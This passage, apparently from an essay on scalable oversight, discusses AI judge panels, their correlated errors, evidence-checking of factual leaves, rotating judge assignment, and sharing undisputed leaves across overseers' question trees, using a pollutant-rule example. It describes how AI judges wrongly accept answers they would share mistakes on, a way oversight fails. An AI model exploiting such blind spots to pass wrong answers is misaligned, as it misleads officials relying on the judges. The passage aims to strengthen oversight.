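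For the factual leaves, checking the evidence would be better than counting votes. When a panel of AI judges accepts a factual claim but its members are likely to share a mistake, *JuryProbe* (2026) sends the claim to be checked against outside evidence. Asking one more model would be a weaker safeguard because a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found.

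Somebody still has to decide which questions are settled. In the pollutant example, Hugh could sincerely argue that the disputed study is so weak that including it would be false balance, and Hannah could argue just as sincerely against excluding it. One way to limit this problem is to report each disagreement with the reason for it. An official could check a statement such as "One overseer rejects the study because it has no control group", and a dissenter with no good reason would be easier to recognise.

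### The cost of several trees

Three complete trees take about three times as much work as one. *CyclicJudge* (2026) addresses a similar problem in testing AI models, where running every judge on every item multiplies the number of judgments by the size of the panel. Its method assigns one judge to each item and rotates the judges, so that their individual biases cancel across the whole test.

Rotation suits a test with hundreds of items, because only the average score matters, but it would work badly for the pollutant rule. If each leaf went to Hannah, Hugh or Omar at random, the study would be accepted two times out of three, and so would the 3% rate. The rule would pass four times out of nine, and the official would see a single confident answer with no sign that it depended on who got which question.

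A better way to save work would be to share the leaves that nobody disputes. The three overseers could use one count of the power plants and one price for the filters, and run separate branches only where their commitments might differ. Most of a large tree might be shareable facts, in which case the second and third trees would take much less work than the first. But the overseers would have to decide in advance which leaves to share, and the reliability of the study looks to Hugh like just another fact.
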